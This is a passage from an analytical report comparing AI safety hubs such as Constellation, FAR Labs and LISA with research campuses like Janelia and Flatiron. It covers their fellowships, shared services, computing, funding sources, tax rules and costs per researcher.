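| Astra Fellowship | Constellation, with mentors | About 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | 4 months, possible extension | $3,850 a week in the US |
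| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | Just under 5 months | Monthly stipend |
| LISA membership | LISA | Until LISA withdraws it | Residents paid varying rates under the early rules |
| FAR Labs membership | FAR.AI | No stated limit | Free for 4 weeks, then fees |
| Janelia group leader | HHMI | Up to 10 years, review at 5 | Salary and full research costs |
| Flatiron Research Fellow | Flatiron's centres | 2 years, usually 3 | $91,000 a year in genomics |

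### Who carries the risk when a term ends

If an Astra fellow and a Janelia group leader both started in September 2026, the fellow would need a new income by March 2027 and would have to look for one while finishing the project. The group leader's first formal review would come in 2031, and the appointment could run until 2036. The group leader would have more security at first, but would also lose more if the 2031 review went badly.

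A group leader on HHMI's campus whose review goes badly cannot move to another organisation there, and may lose a home in HHMI's housing along with the job. The specialised microscopes and the people who run them stay behind. When a fellowship at Constellation ends, the fellow loses a stipend and a desk, but dozens of organisations in the same building might be hiring. The fellow can also continue a project built on open-source models elsewhere, if someone else pays for the computing.

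Constellation's staff connect Astra fellows with employers and advise those who want to start an organisation. Constellation expects many fellows to join their mentors' organisations. Aryan Bhatt, for example, was an Astra fellow under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, then took a job at Redwood, where he now runs a team and mentors Astra fellows himself. An employer that has watched someone work for five months takes less risk in hiring them than one that relies on interviews. The fellow bears that risk instead, by accepting a short post with no promise of a job.

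Visiting Fellows face the least risk, because most of them have a job or grant to return to. Employees of a member organisation are secure as long as their employer is. Fellows at the Flatiron campus, like Astra's, have to leave for another employer, but they do so after two or three years rather than five months, by which time they may have several papers to show.

The selectors also take a risk. Janelia describes each hire as a bet of millions of dollars, so it has reason to choose slowly and to prefer people who have already shown originality. Choosing the wrong Astra fellow wastes some months of stipend, computing and a mentor's time. A hub can therefore try more people from outside the field, including some it would not want to employ for five years.

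### Where fellows go next

Constellation reports that more than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at employers including Redwood, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the US and British government institutes. Constellation collected the figure itself and uses it to recruit. It doesn't give the size of the cohort or explain how it decided which jobs count as safety work.

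Constellation also gives no comparison group. Astra's selectors choose capable, motivated people who already want safety jobs, and some of them would have found one without the fellowship. Constellation could test how much the fellowship matters by following applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. The fellowship would have changed little if 75% of them also worked in AI safety a few years later, but a great deal if 30% did.

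Former fellows' accounts offer some evidence that the programmes help people's careers. Michael Chen worked with METR, which measures what AI systems can do, during Astra and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Alex Mallen, a former Visiting Fellow, thinks that without the fellowship he probably wouldn't have got a job at Redwood, at least within the following year. His claim is plausible, and it suggests that the fellowship may have helped him get a job sooner rather than made his career possible. But Constellation chose both accounts for its website, which is unlikely to feature people the programmes didn't help.

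Other programmes report different outcomes. More than 80% of Anthropic's first cohort produced published research, according to Almeida (2026), but this measures their output during the fellowship, not their later jobs. Pivotal reported that 70% of the fellows in a recent cohort who applied for an extension received funding for up to six more months. That figure excludes fellows who didn't apply, and an extension only postpones the search for a job. Neither figure comes with a comparison group. Janelia and Flatiron give no equivalent figures in their advertisements for group leaders and fellows, so an applicant cannot compare these outcomes between a hub and a campus.

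## Shared services: offices, administration, computing and laboratories

A researcher at a hub gets an office from the host but has to find most research support elsewhere, perhaps from an employer, a funder or a company that rents out computers. Janelia and Flatiron scientists get both from their employer.

### Offices, meals and events at the hubs

Constellation occupies seven floors of its Berkeley building and houses more than 25 organisations, according to the page advertising its Founders Residency, a six-month stay for people starting AI safety organisations. An earlier job advertisement, *Site Operations Lead*, listed five floors. The site operations lead hires vendors, oversees the porters who restock snacks and clear dishes, answers researchers' requests about the building, and tracks how much people use the desks and meeting rooms.

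Constellation's staff page lists 33 people. Four work in site operations, including the lead, a facilities specialist, an IT specialist and the chef. Seven work in shared services, which provides systems, planning and office support. Eight run the research programmes, five organise events and briefings, and two help founders and growing organisations. Three handle personnel, finance and compliance for Constellation itself, and the remaining four are its leaders. A Redwood researcher can ask Constellation's IT specialist for help with dropped video calls, but has to ask a colleague at Redwood about experiments that keep crashing.

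Member organisations supply their own managers, while Constellation's research managers work with fellows. For the Astra Fellowship, they hold individual and group meetings and office hours, and answer questions on Slack. They can notice a stalled project that a mentor who meets a fellow once a week might miss. Constellation also runs weekly seminars, workshops and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis.

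FAR.AI gives people at FAR Labs adjustable desks, large monitors, wired internet and catered lunch and dinner. The rooms at FAR Labs range from one-person call booths to an event space for 50. When FAR.AI first invited applications, it also offered private offices and a gym. The *Co-working Space Manager* handles building access, visitor check-in, room bookings and the rules for working after hours.

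LISA gives the programmes it hosts similar basics, including a full workstation, access at any hour, breakfast food and lunchtime talks. Participants get credits for meeting rooms and phone booths, which should stop one group from booking them all. According to LISA's introductory announcement, early residents could also get lunches, dinners and help with immigration and accommodation.

A host can't easily offer immigration help to everyone in its building, because a work visa normally ties a person to an employer and the host doesn't employ most occupants. Constellation's visa support therefore goes mainly to fellows, and those who are foreign students at American universities still need approval from the university official who oversees student visas. Constellation thinks it can probably sponsor a few founders in its residency, but it confirms this only after accepting them, and they may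 have to start late.

### Fiscal sponsorship

A new team may win a grant before it has a legal entity that can receive the money. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and holds the grant for the team and pays the team's costs. The arrangement also lets the team receive money from donors who can give only to charities.

Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes how one US nonprofit divides work with the teams it sponsors. The sponsor pays the team, keeps the books, files tax returns and checks that the money serves a charitable purpose. The team does the research, finds the funding and manages its own people. Convergence charges about 7% of what a team spends and accepts only teams that expect to spend at least $100,000 a year. A sponsored team that raised $300,000 could spend about $280,000 on its project and would owe a fee of about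 $20,000. Ashgro, another sponsor of AI safety projects, usually charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue.

Liability depends on the sponsorship agreement. In one common form, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs the staff and signs the contracts. If the team's leader dismisses someone unfairly or leaves a supplier unpaid, the sponsor faces the claim. In another form, the team has its own company and the sponsor only passes on grants. The company is responsible for its debts and staff, but the sponsor still answers to the funder for how the money is used. In either case, a careful sponsor will want a say over contracts and spending.

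FAR.AI has been a sponsor as well as a host. The Safe AI Forum, which organises international meetings of scientists about extreme AI risk, began as a FAR.AI project in 2023 and left after gaining its own nonprofit status. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), both sides had always intended the arrangement to be temporary. The separation was not complete, because Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, joined the forum's board in a personal capacity.

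LISA's early plan included fiscal sponsorship too. LISA offered to act as employer of record, meaning the legal employer of someone whose work another person or organisation directs. It made these offers before the Charity Commission registered it, so a funder that gave only to registered charities could not have used LISA as a sponsor then. It is unclear whether LISA still offers either service.

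Constellation gives founders in its residency neither fiscal sponsorship nor back-office support, so a team there would need its own charity or a sponsor such as Ashgro. This is less convenient but less risky for the team. If one host held a team's grant, employed its staff and supplied its desks, a dispute over any of these could threaten the others, and the team would depend on the host almost as much as a Janelia group leader depends on HHMI.

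### Janelia's specialists

Janelia lists 20 support teams. They cover scientific computing, genomics, electron microscopy, viral tools (engineered viruses that carry genes into cells) and a vivarium, where staff care for the research animals. Other staff design and build instruments. Group leaders get access to these services with the job.

In 2019, Janelia's director, Gerry Rubin, and HHMI's president, Erin O'Shea, estimated in *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* that a group leader with two staff and access to the shared services can do as much as a typical academic group of five. They ran the institution and gave no supporting measurements, so the estimate is better treated as an informed opinion.

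More than 350 scientists worked at Janelia at the time. The 41 laboratories had 190 people besides their leaders, which leaves roughly 120 scientists in support groups and project teams, or about one for every two people in the laboratories.

If ten laboratories each need an electron microscopist for five weeks a year, none of them could justify the salary alone. Ten university professors could try to share it through their grants, but the job would be at risk whenever one grant ended. HHMI can pay the microscopist for the whole year, accept a few idle weeks and keep the post when one laboratory closes. It can also offer such specialists a career. Rubin and O'Shea reported that three-quarters of Janelia's research staff with six-figure salaries were not group leaders.

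Constellation's chef makes sense for the same reason, because a member organisation with six staff could not employ one but dozens of organisations can share one. Sharing a chef is easy because everyone needs lunch. Sharing specialist scientific staff also requires enough researchers doing related work, which HHMI can ensure because it chooses Janelia's research areas.

Janelia created project teams of staff scientists because its small laboratories could invent new tools but often could not produce them on a large enough scale. The teams turn prototypes into products that other laboratories can rely on. A project scientist guides each team, with advice from group leaders and senior managers.

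One team develops proteins that glow when neurons are active. Its staff are mainly protein engineers and people who can test many variants quickly, and the neuroscientists who use the sensors may not have these skills. Another team maps the wiring of the fly brain with electron microscopes and image-analysis software. A group leader who wants a project team to work on a new tool presumably has to persuade the managers that other laboratories will use it.

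### Flatiron's computing centre

Flatiron's main shared service is its Scientific Computing Core, a team that runs everything from supercomputers to desktop machines solely for Flatiron's researchers. According to the Simons Foundation's *Scientific Computing Core*, the main cluster has 91,000 processor cores and 300 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in modern AI. A second cluster, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center houses and helps manage, has 41,000 cores and 128 GPUs.

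The main cluster has probably grown since then. *Flatiron Summer Workshops*, a set of training slides from the Flatiron Institute, lists about 140,000 cores and 678 GPUs. The slides have no year, but the foundation's lower figures came with a plan to add 20,000 cores, which suggests that those figures are older.

A mentor requests a new researcher's account on the cluster. To run a job, the researcher writes a short file listing the processors, memory and time the job needs, and sends it to a scheduler, a program that decides when each job runs. Smaller requests tend to start sooner. Test jobs get priority but have strict limits. Larger jobs normally run on machines set aside for the researcher's own centre. Once a year, researchers enter estimates of their storage and computing use, and they can check their actual use against these estimates.

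The team also provides ready-made software and answers questions. Flatiron staff wrote a program that runs thousands of small, independent tasks and lets a researcher restart only those that fail.

| Place | Workplace services | Administrative help | Computing | Specialist research support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | Desks, rooms, meals, events | Visas for some fellows and founders | Budgets for Astra's empirical fellows | Research managers for fellows |
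| FAR Labs | Desks, rooms, meals, events | Has sponsored one outside project | No cluster advertised | None advertised for members |
| LISA | Desks, rooms, talks | Immigration help and fiscal sponsorship in its early plan | No cluster advertised | None advertised for members |
| Janelia | Laboratories, offices, housing, childcare | From HHMI, as employer | Its own computing teams | 20 support teams, plus project teams |
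| Flatiron | Offices | From the Simons Foundation, as employer | Two clusters | Scientific Computing Core |

### Computing without a common owner

None of the three hubs advertises a computing cluster for its occupants. Constellation instead gives Astra's empirical fellows monthly computing budgets. If GPUs rented for $2.50 an hour each, the maximum budget would keep eight running day and night. These fellows don't have to wait behind another organisation's jobs, but they have to do more of the setup themselves, and the money stops when the fellowship ends.

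Other occupants rely on their employers and funders. Some have used a cluster that belongs to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. One example is *The Reversal Curse*, which found that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". LISA's early funding proposal listed it among papers with authors who worked mainly from its office, and CAIS lists it among papers its cluster supported. The researchers could get desks from one organisation and computing from another without either needing to control the project.

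CAIS's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 GPUs that are free to use, with staff to help users. But CAIS now accepts new outside applications only from researchers whose AI safety work has a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. CAIS therefore doesn't have to judge every applicant itself, but a researcher at LISA with a different funder can't apply.

A hub that bought its own cluster would have to decide how to pay for it. Suppose LISA bought 64 GPUs. Equal charges would be unfair to BlueDot, which runs courses and would need far less computing than a team that trains models. Charging by the hour would be fairer, but LISA would have to cover the cost of idle machines, and members could switch to a commercial provider whenever one was cheaper. A grant could pay for the whole cluster, but LISA would still have to decide whose jobs ran first.

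That decision would be hardest just before a conference deadline, when several teams might want all 64 GPUs in the same week. Flatiron's managers can settle such a dispute because the teams have the same employer. LISA would have to rank the experiments of independent organisations, some of them possibly competitors. It could instead give everyone a fixed share, but then some GPUs might be idle while the team with the most urgent experiment waited.

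The Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre for research on natural and artificial intelligence, uses a committee to make some decisions about access to its computing cluster. Under its rules (Kempner Institute, 2024), faculty apply each academic year for their laboratory staff to use the cluster and report on how they have used it. The committee alone decides, case by case, whether outside collaborators get access. Other Harvard faculty may get time on the cluster and help from its engineers by answering a call for proposals. A hub could copy these rules, but its committee would be made up of either members who wanted the same GPUs or host staff who would gain power over members' research.

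Funders have sometimes paid for one laboratory's computing. In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.44 million over three years for a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* (2022). Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Hofvarpnir Studios built and maintained the cluster. Steinhardt's laboratory was the main user, though researchers at another Berkeley centre could also use it.

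Three years later, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.59 million for the university so that the laboratory could buy its own computing (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*, 2025). Neither grant record gives a reason for the change. Buying directly would at least let the laboratory choose computing that suited its experiments, without a separate organisation to run a cluster.

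A hub can still offer computing on a smaller scale. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports new technologies, has hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers projects grants, office space and computing. In early 2026, Foresight advertised for a part-time contractor to maintain the GPU machines and servers in San Francisco (*Systems Administrator & Compute Support*), so a small cluster may need only part of one person's time. Foresight also avoids some of the problem because it selects the projects it funds and so has more influence over their research than LISA has over Apollo's.

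### Confidential work in a shared building

Some AI safety organisations handle information they have promised to keep secret. For example, a company that lets outsiders test an unreleased model will usually restrict what they can say about it. At Constellation, the testers may share a building with funders, government staff and people from rival AI companies, any of whom could see a results table left open on a screen.

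Private offices and call booths reduce the risk of leaks. FAR Labs also controls access to its building and IT systems. LISA lets member organisations reserve private offices when it has any free. It can also remove someone who leaks a result, though this would not undo the leak. None of the three hubs appears to publish rules for confidential work, so members probably rely on their own contracts and on staff being careful about what they discuss in shared spaces.

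A shared cluster would add to the risk, because the people who administer a computer system can usually read the files on it. Flatiron's GPU machines can each run several people's jobs at once, which is an efficient use of expensive equipment when the users share an employer. At a hub, the same setting could put one organisation's unreleased model on a machine that a competitor was also using.

The host could separate the users more strictly, but would then lose some of the savings from sharing. An organisation that rents its own computing controls the passwords and can show an AI company exactly who has access. This is a good reason to prefer separate budgets for confidential work, even when a common cluster would be cheaper.

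### Which campus services alignment research needs

Alignment researchers don't need most of what makes Janelia expensive, including its animal care, cell culture and electron microscopes. A team testing whether an AI system could help someone carry out a biological experiment might need a laboratory, but it could rent one for the length of the study.

Computing is useful to some hub occupants but nearly irrelevant to others. Constellation offers computing budgets to Astra fellows in the empirical stream. A host that spent heavily on a cluster would favour people who run experiments over people who work on policy.

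Shared engineers would probably be the most useful service for a hub to copy. A three-person organisation at LISA may need an engineer to speed up its experiments for a month, but not for a year. HHMI solves the same problem for Janelia's laboratories. Two or three engineers on the host's payroll could also maintain software that several members use to test models, much as Janelia's project teams maintain tools for outside laboratories. The host would still have to decide which members the engineers helped first. That would be easier if the engineers worked mainly on public software, since members would have fewer secrets to protect and could all use the result.

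Access to advanced models depends largely on the companies that make them. Researchers in either setting can download open models or pay for commercial ones, but neither a host nor a philanthropy can give them an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI work with models or services available to outsiders, so even a fellowship with the developer may not include access to unreleased ones.

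## Where the money comes from and what it buys

HHMI funds a Janelia scientist's salary, laboratory and desk from one budget. At a hub, the host usually pays for the desk and the employer pays the salary, although much of the money for both may come from the same donor.

### Grants to the hubs

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the largest known donors to all three hubs. They give mainly through Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The grant records therefore list sums that Open Philanthropy "recommended", even though another body may have sent the money.

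LISA received three grants in about sixteen months. The first was £640,000 over two years for its shared office, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then recommended £563,600 for general support, which LISA could spend on any part of its work. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) lists a third grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025, also for general support. The first grant apparently dates from November 2023 and the second from July 2024, since each later record gives the date of the grant before it.

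Open Philanthropy meant the first grant to last two years but added to it after eight months, and again eight months after that. LISA must have grown faster or cost more than its funder first expected. The change to general support also gave LISA more freedom. It could use that money to pay the chief executive it advertised for in early 2025, which a grant for an office might not have allowed.

According to Good Ventures, FAR.AI received $1.7 million over three years for FAR Labs. It had already received a grant in March 2023, the month the hub opened. Since the $1.7 million is for the hub, FAR.AI presumably can't spend it on its own machine-learning projects.

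Constellation has received far more. Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended $3 million for the Berkeley office while it was still a Redwood project, and Open Philanthropy's *Constellation General Support* records a later grant of $3.2 million. In June 2024, Constellation received two grants totalling $16.75 million for programmes and their running costs, including research, alignment workshops, residencies and fellowships (Good Ventures, *Constellation*, 2024). Within a year, Constellation's main funder had gone from paying for an office to paying for much of the work done there.

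| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose and term |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Probably November 2023 | £640,000 | Shared office, two years |
| LISA | Probably July 2024 | £563,600 | General support |
| LISA | March 2025 | £1,268,000 | General support |
| FAR.AI | After March 2023 | $1.7 million | FAR Labs, three years |
| Constellation, then part of Redwood | June 2023 | $3 million | Office space |
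| Constellation | After June 2023 | $3.2 million | General support |
| Constellation | June 2024 | $16.75 million | Programmes and operating costs, in two grants |

These grants come to just under $28 million, and more than four-fifths of that went to Constellation. The total leaves out FAR Labs' first grant and anything the funder chose not to publish.

### What the accounts confirm

Constellation's 2023 Form 990, the public tax return that US charities file each year, reports revenue of about $5.96 million, according to Cause IQ. Of that, $4.34 million came from Redwood, which transferred a grant restricted to Constellation along with other assets. Other donations came to only about $550,000, so the $3.2 million grant for general support either passed through Redwood or arrived later. Constellation spent $2.8 million in 2023.

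The 2024 return is harder to reconcile with the grants. Lucido Data gives revenue of $12.6 million, while Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, a profile by a company that sells banking services to nonprofits, gives $13.1 million. Both figures are at least $3.6 million less than the combined total of the two June 2024 grants. American charities normally count a promised grant as revenue immediately unless it has conditions, so part of the money was probably conditional or counted in another year.

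Constellation's assets also rose by $13.8 million in 2024, more than its total revenue that year, so some of those assets must have matching debts or obligations. Money that the funder paid early on a conditional grant would have this effect, and so would a long office lease, because accounting rules count the right to use a building as an asset and the future rent as a debt. The $18.3 million on Constellation's balance sheet is therefore poor evidence of how long it could run without new grants.

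LISA's accounts offer a weaker check. In September 2025, eight months after LISA became a registered charity, the Charity Commission register still had no accounts for it. LISA had filed accounts as a company for June 2023 to June 2024. Endole, a company-data site, puts its turnover for that period below £1 million and its balance sheet below £500,000. These figures are too imprecise to confirm the first grant, because they would fit whether LISA had received all of it or only half.

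### Fees and other donors

Constellation earned $1.06 million in 2023 from "program services", the tax form's term for what a charity charges for its work. At a hub, most of this is probably fees from occupants. The income made up 18% of revenue and equaled 38% of spending, so donors still paid for most of the office.

Some fees also come indirectly from donors. Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can General Support* lists a separate grant of £14,500 to the Oxford AI Safety Initiative, a group outside the three hubs, for access to a shared office. If a member organisation in Berkeley pays its fees from a Coefficient Giving grant, the host will record the fees as earned income but still depend on Coefficient Giving for them.

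Constellation's income may have changed since 2023, because Anthropic and OpenAI might be paying for its help with their fellowships. None of the three appears to have published the terms.

Few other donors could replace Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimated in mid-2026 that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 through 226 public grants, nearly three-quarters of the total from all the funders it listed. The digest expected Coefficient Giving to give $1 billion in 2026 but its share to fall to about 56%, mainly because of two other funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was on track to give about $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, $250 million after giving nothing to AI safety in 2025. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money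 may be counted twice when one funder gives through another.

Lightcone Commons, a fund that began in 2026 and expected to give $20 million that year, gets its first money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. A host that won a grant from it would list a new funder in its accounts, but part of its income would still come from Moskovitz.

### Hosts and occupants with the same funder

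If one donor supports a host and most of its members, a cut by that donor would reduce both the host's grants and its fee income. None of the three hubs appears to publish its members' funders, so the exact overlap is unknown, though the grant records identify some of it.

ARENA, a training programme and early occupant of LISA, received £845,790 from Open Philanthropy in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Its previous grant came in July 2024, apparently the same month as LISA's second. The grants to ARENA, LISA and FAR Labs all come from one Open Philanthropy programme, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which pays to bring people into the field and support them. A cut to that budget could therefore affect two hubs and an occupant in the same year. Coefficient Giving has also funded BlueDot, another LISA occupant.

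Other occupants are less exposed. Leap Labs, a start-up, can look for investors and customers. Anthropic pays its own fellows, and some hub users, such as Lionel Levine of Cornell, have university posts. A hub with more occupants like these would have steadier fee income, although a downturn in the AI industry might hurt start-ups and company fellowships at the same time.

Without donations, Constellation would have had to charge about 2.6 times its actual fees to cover its spending in 2023. If a donor had stopped funding both Constellation and one of its member organisations, that member could hardly have paid the increase.

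### Campus budgets

HHMI pays for Janelia from the returns on its endowment. An undated Janelia flyer lists an annual operating budget of $130 million and a staff of about 600. The flyer mentions a search for a new research area, which suggests it dates from around 2019. Rubin and O'Shea wrote in 2019 that Janelia took just under 15% of HHMI's operating budget.

Together, the two figures imply that HHMI was spending about $870 million a year. An institution that spends 4% of its investments each year would need nearly $22 billion invested to sustain that. HHMI's biggest expense was its 300 investigators at other institutions, so it would have been a very large funder of biology even without Janelia.

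HHMI built Janelia instead of adding 60 investigators to its existing 300, the alternative under discussion in 2001. Those investigators would have worked in universities that already had laboratories, whereas Janelia needed new buildings and a permanent support staff. Rubin and O'Shea argued that the campus was worth it because it made tools that HHMI's investigators generally did not. They conceded that it would take another ten years to judge how much those tools mattered.

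A single owner can expand without asking anyone else for money. In 2019 HHMI planned a third research area at Janelia, which would raise the number of group leaders from roughly 45 to 60. A hub that wanted to grow by a third would probably have to persuade its main funder first. But Janelia refuses government grants, so it has little else to fall back on if HHMI's investments do badly for several years.

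The best public figures for Flatiron come from its first months. In early 2017 it had 60 staff and expected to grow to 250 and cost about $80 million a year, according to Inside Philanthropy's *"You Get Ideas." Inside a Top Science Foundation's Most Ambitious Project Yet*. That annual cost was about 4% of the Simons Foundation's assets, then around $2 billion. The foundation was also keeping up its grants to outside scientists and could hardly have paid for both from investment returns alone, so it probably relied on new gifts from Jim and Marilyn Simons, whose fortune the article put at $18 billion.

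Both the foundation and the institute have grown since 2017, so those amounts are out of date. But they show that Flatiron started with a living donor who could keep adding money. HHMI's founder, the industrialist Howard Hughes, died in 1976, and Janelia depends on how well HHMI invests the money it already has.

### Tax rules behind the two structures

American law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it fits one of several exceptions, such as having broad public support, which makes it a public charity. Holdings lists Constellation as a public charity, with a tax ruling from January 2024.

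The usual public support test covers five years of donations. At least a third of a charity's support must come from the public or from government, and gifts from any one donor count as public only up to 2% of the total. Suppose a host raises $50 million over five years, with $40 million from one foundation, $5 million from another, and $100,000 from each of 50 people. The cap is $1 million, so each foundation's gift counts as $1 million and the 50 smaller gifts count in full. Public support is $7 million, or 14%, so the host fails the test.

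A charity whose public support is between 10% and a third of its total can still qualify if it shows that it is trying to attract more. Grants from other public charities usually count in full, unless the original donor earmarked them. Another version of the test counts fees, up to a limit for each payer. New charities don't have to pass the test in their first five years, so Constellation, which dates from 2023, would probably first face it in 2028.

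A host that failed the test would become a private foundation. It would have to pay tax on its investment income and follow strict rules on dealings with insiders, and other foundations would have to supervise their grants to it more closely. An American host therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to find a second and third donor. England has no equivalent test. LISA's charitable status depends on its purposes, so it could keep that status with one donor.

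Good Ventures files its taxes as a private foundation, as the title of its *Return of Private Foundation* indicates. Each year such a foundation must spend roughly 5% of the value of its investments on charitable work, and it has until the end of the following year to do so. Grants to a hub count towards the total, and so do the salaries of scientists the foundation employs. With assets of $2 billion, the Simons Foundation would have had to spend about $100 million a year, and Flatiron's $80 million could have met most of that.

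HHMI, by contrast, is a medical research organisation, a legal category for charities that carry out medical research themselves in conjunction with hospitals. Such organisations aren't private foundations, so the 5% rule doesn't apply to them. They generally have to spend at least 3.5% of their endowment each year on research they conduct. On an endowment of $20 billion, that is $700 million, compared with $1 billion under the 5% rule.

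An organisation that mainly gave grants to universities, rather than conducting research itself, would not qualify as a medical research organisation under US tax law, so HHMI has good reason to keep its university-based investigators on its own payroll. Its spending at Janelia plainly goes on its own research. Coefficient Giving has no comparable reason to employ alignment researchers directly.

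### Cost per person

FAR Labs' three-year grant averages about $567,000 a year, or about $14,000 for each of its roughly 40 members. By Constellation's figures, the stipend and maximum computing budget for an Astra fellow in the empirical stream total about $117,000 over five months. Janelia's $130 million a year comes to about $217,000 for each of its 600 employees.

| Place or programme | Cost per person | What the figure covers |
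|---|---|---|
| FAR Labs | About $14,000 a year | The donor's share of a desk, meals and events |
| Astra, empirical stream | About $117,000 for five months | Stipend and maximum computing |
| Janelia | About $217,000 a year | Salaries, laboratories and support services |
| Flatiron, 2017 plan | About $320,000 a year | Salaries, computing and rented offices |

The differences in the first column mostly reflect what each payer buys. FAR Labs' grant does not cover members' own fees or the salaries of members who work for other organisations. Astra's figure includes pay but leaves out the desk, the research managers and the mentors' time. Over a full year it would come to about $281,000, more than Janelia's figure. Fellows in strategy and governance cost much less, about $44,000 for five months including travel.

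Janelia's figure covers nearly everything, but its 600 employees include cooks, administrators and animal carers. The budget comes to about $371,000 for each of the 350 scientists Rubin and O'Shea counted, or $2.9 million for each of the roughly 45 group leaders. The larger number is closer to what HHMI commits when it lets one person pursue an idea with the whole campus in support. Some of the money also benefits outsiders, since Janelia gives visiting scientists free use of four advanced microscopes and has sent dyes, sensors and fly lines to laboratories around the world.

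Constellation's cost per user is hard to estimate because its user count is more recent than its revenue figure, and the money pays for workshops and fellowships as well as desks. Dividing its 2024 revenue of $12.6 million by its 200 weekly users gives $63,000 each. LISA doesn't publish a total number of users, so its cost per person can't be calculated from its grants.

A fairer comparison adds what a member organisation spends on the researcher at the desk. The estimate below uses published stipends and fees instead of any one organisation's accounts. It assumes pay of $150,000, halfway between Astra's full-year stipend (about $101,000) and Anthropic's US fellows stipend (about $200,000), plus 20% for payroll taxes and benefits. The computing budget for experiments is Astra's maximum for twelve months. Administration costs 7% of pay, benefits and computing, the rate Convergence charges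 the teams it sponsors.

The cost of a desk also needs adjusting, because the donor's $14,000 doesn't include members' fees. If fees covered the same share of costs at FAR Labs as they did at Constellation in 2023, they would add nearly $9,000, bringing the total to about $23,000.

| Annual cost at a hub | Policy researcher | Researcher who runs experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $150,000 | $150,000 |
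| Payroll taxes and benefits | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Computing | None | $180,000 |
| Administration | $12,600 | $25,200 |
| Desk, meals and events | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| Total | $215,600 | $408,200 |

On these assumptions, a policy researcher at a hub costs about as much as an average Janelia employee, and a heavy user of computing costs more than an average Janelia scientist. The policy researcher would cost about $152,000 a year at Astra's rate of pay and about $280,000 at Anthropic's. A researcher who used half as much computing as the heavy user would cost about $312,000. Janelia's figures are several years old, so its costs today are probably higher.

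Hubs cost a donor little when the donor pays only for the desk and someone else pays the researcher, so the estimate doesn't support the idea that hubs do research cheaply. Janelia could employ two or three people for the $567,000 a year that goes to FAR Labs. But if Coefficient Giving also pays the salaries of many FAR Labs members, its cost for each of those members is close to the total in the table.

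Such a donor can still compare the hub with an ordinary office. The $14,000 is between 3% and 7% of the full cost of a researcher, so the grant is worth its cost if working at FAR Labs makes that person's work at least 7% more valuable. The required gain is smaller in practice, since the researcher would need a desk somewhere anyway.

### Anthropic's listing and its founders' pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The listing valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

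These are promises, and the founders could keep them without giving a hub anything. Global health and animal welfare groups are also preparing for the money, and the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will soon give to a savings programme for American children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. The founders' pledge would also shrink to $56 billion if Anthropic's share price halved.

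Anthropic's 5,300 employees may give sooner or more widely than the founders, and the company matches their gifts of shares with its own shares. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a hub that needs money this winter can't count on their gifts.

The grants hubs have received are tiny by comparison. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, and just under $28 million of that appears in the three hubs' records. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that the organization might grow a lot in response to the expected new money, but he did not expect it to dominate.

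If the founders gave away 5% of their pledge each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, more than half of the funder bulletin's forecast for Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending on it. If hubs received 1% of that $560 million, they would share $5.6 million a year, about ten times FAR Labs' annual grant. Apart from the size of the pledge, the inputs to this calculation are guesses.

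New donors would make it easier for a host to survive the loss of its main funder, and in the United States they would help with the public-support test. But they might spread the financial risk less than expected. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. If that nonprofit pays for AI safety work, hubs could have several donors whose wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, which might also make the hubs less independent.

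A large gift could also endow a hub. At a spending rate of 4% a year, $14 million would permanently replace FAR Labs' current grant, and the host would no longer have to reapply every few years. That sum is small compared with the pledge. A donor might hesitate to endow an organisation that is only three years old, since an endowment is hard to take back if the hub stops being useful.

The same money could pay for a campus instead. An alignment institute on Janelia's scale would need an endowment of about $3.25 billion, or 3% of what the founders have pledged, to spend $130 million a year at a 4% payout rate. It would also need several hundred staff, and many of the researchers it would most want to hire already work for the hubs' member organisations.

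## Whether working side by side produces collaboration

A donor who pays for a desk at FAR Labs gets little more than office space unless the people there improve one another's work. HHMI was counting on the same effect, on a larger scale, when it built Janelia to bring several disciplines together. A shared building helps in this way only if its occupants meet, learn who knows what, trust each other enough to discuss unfinished work, and then work on something together.

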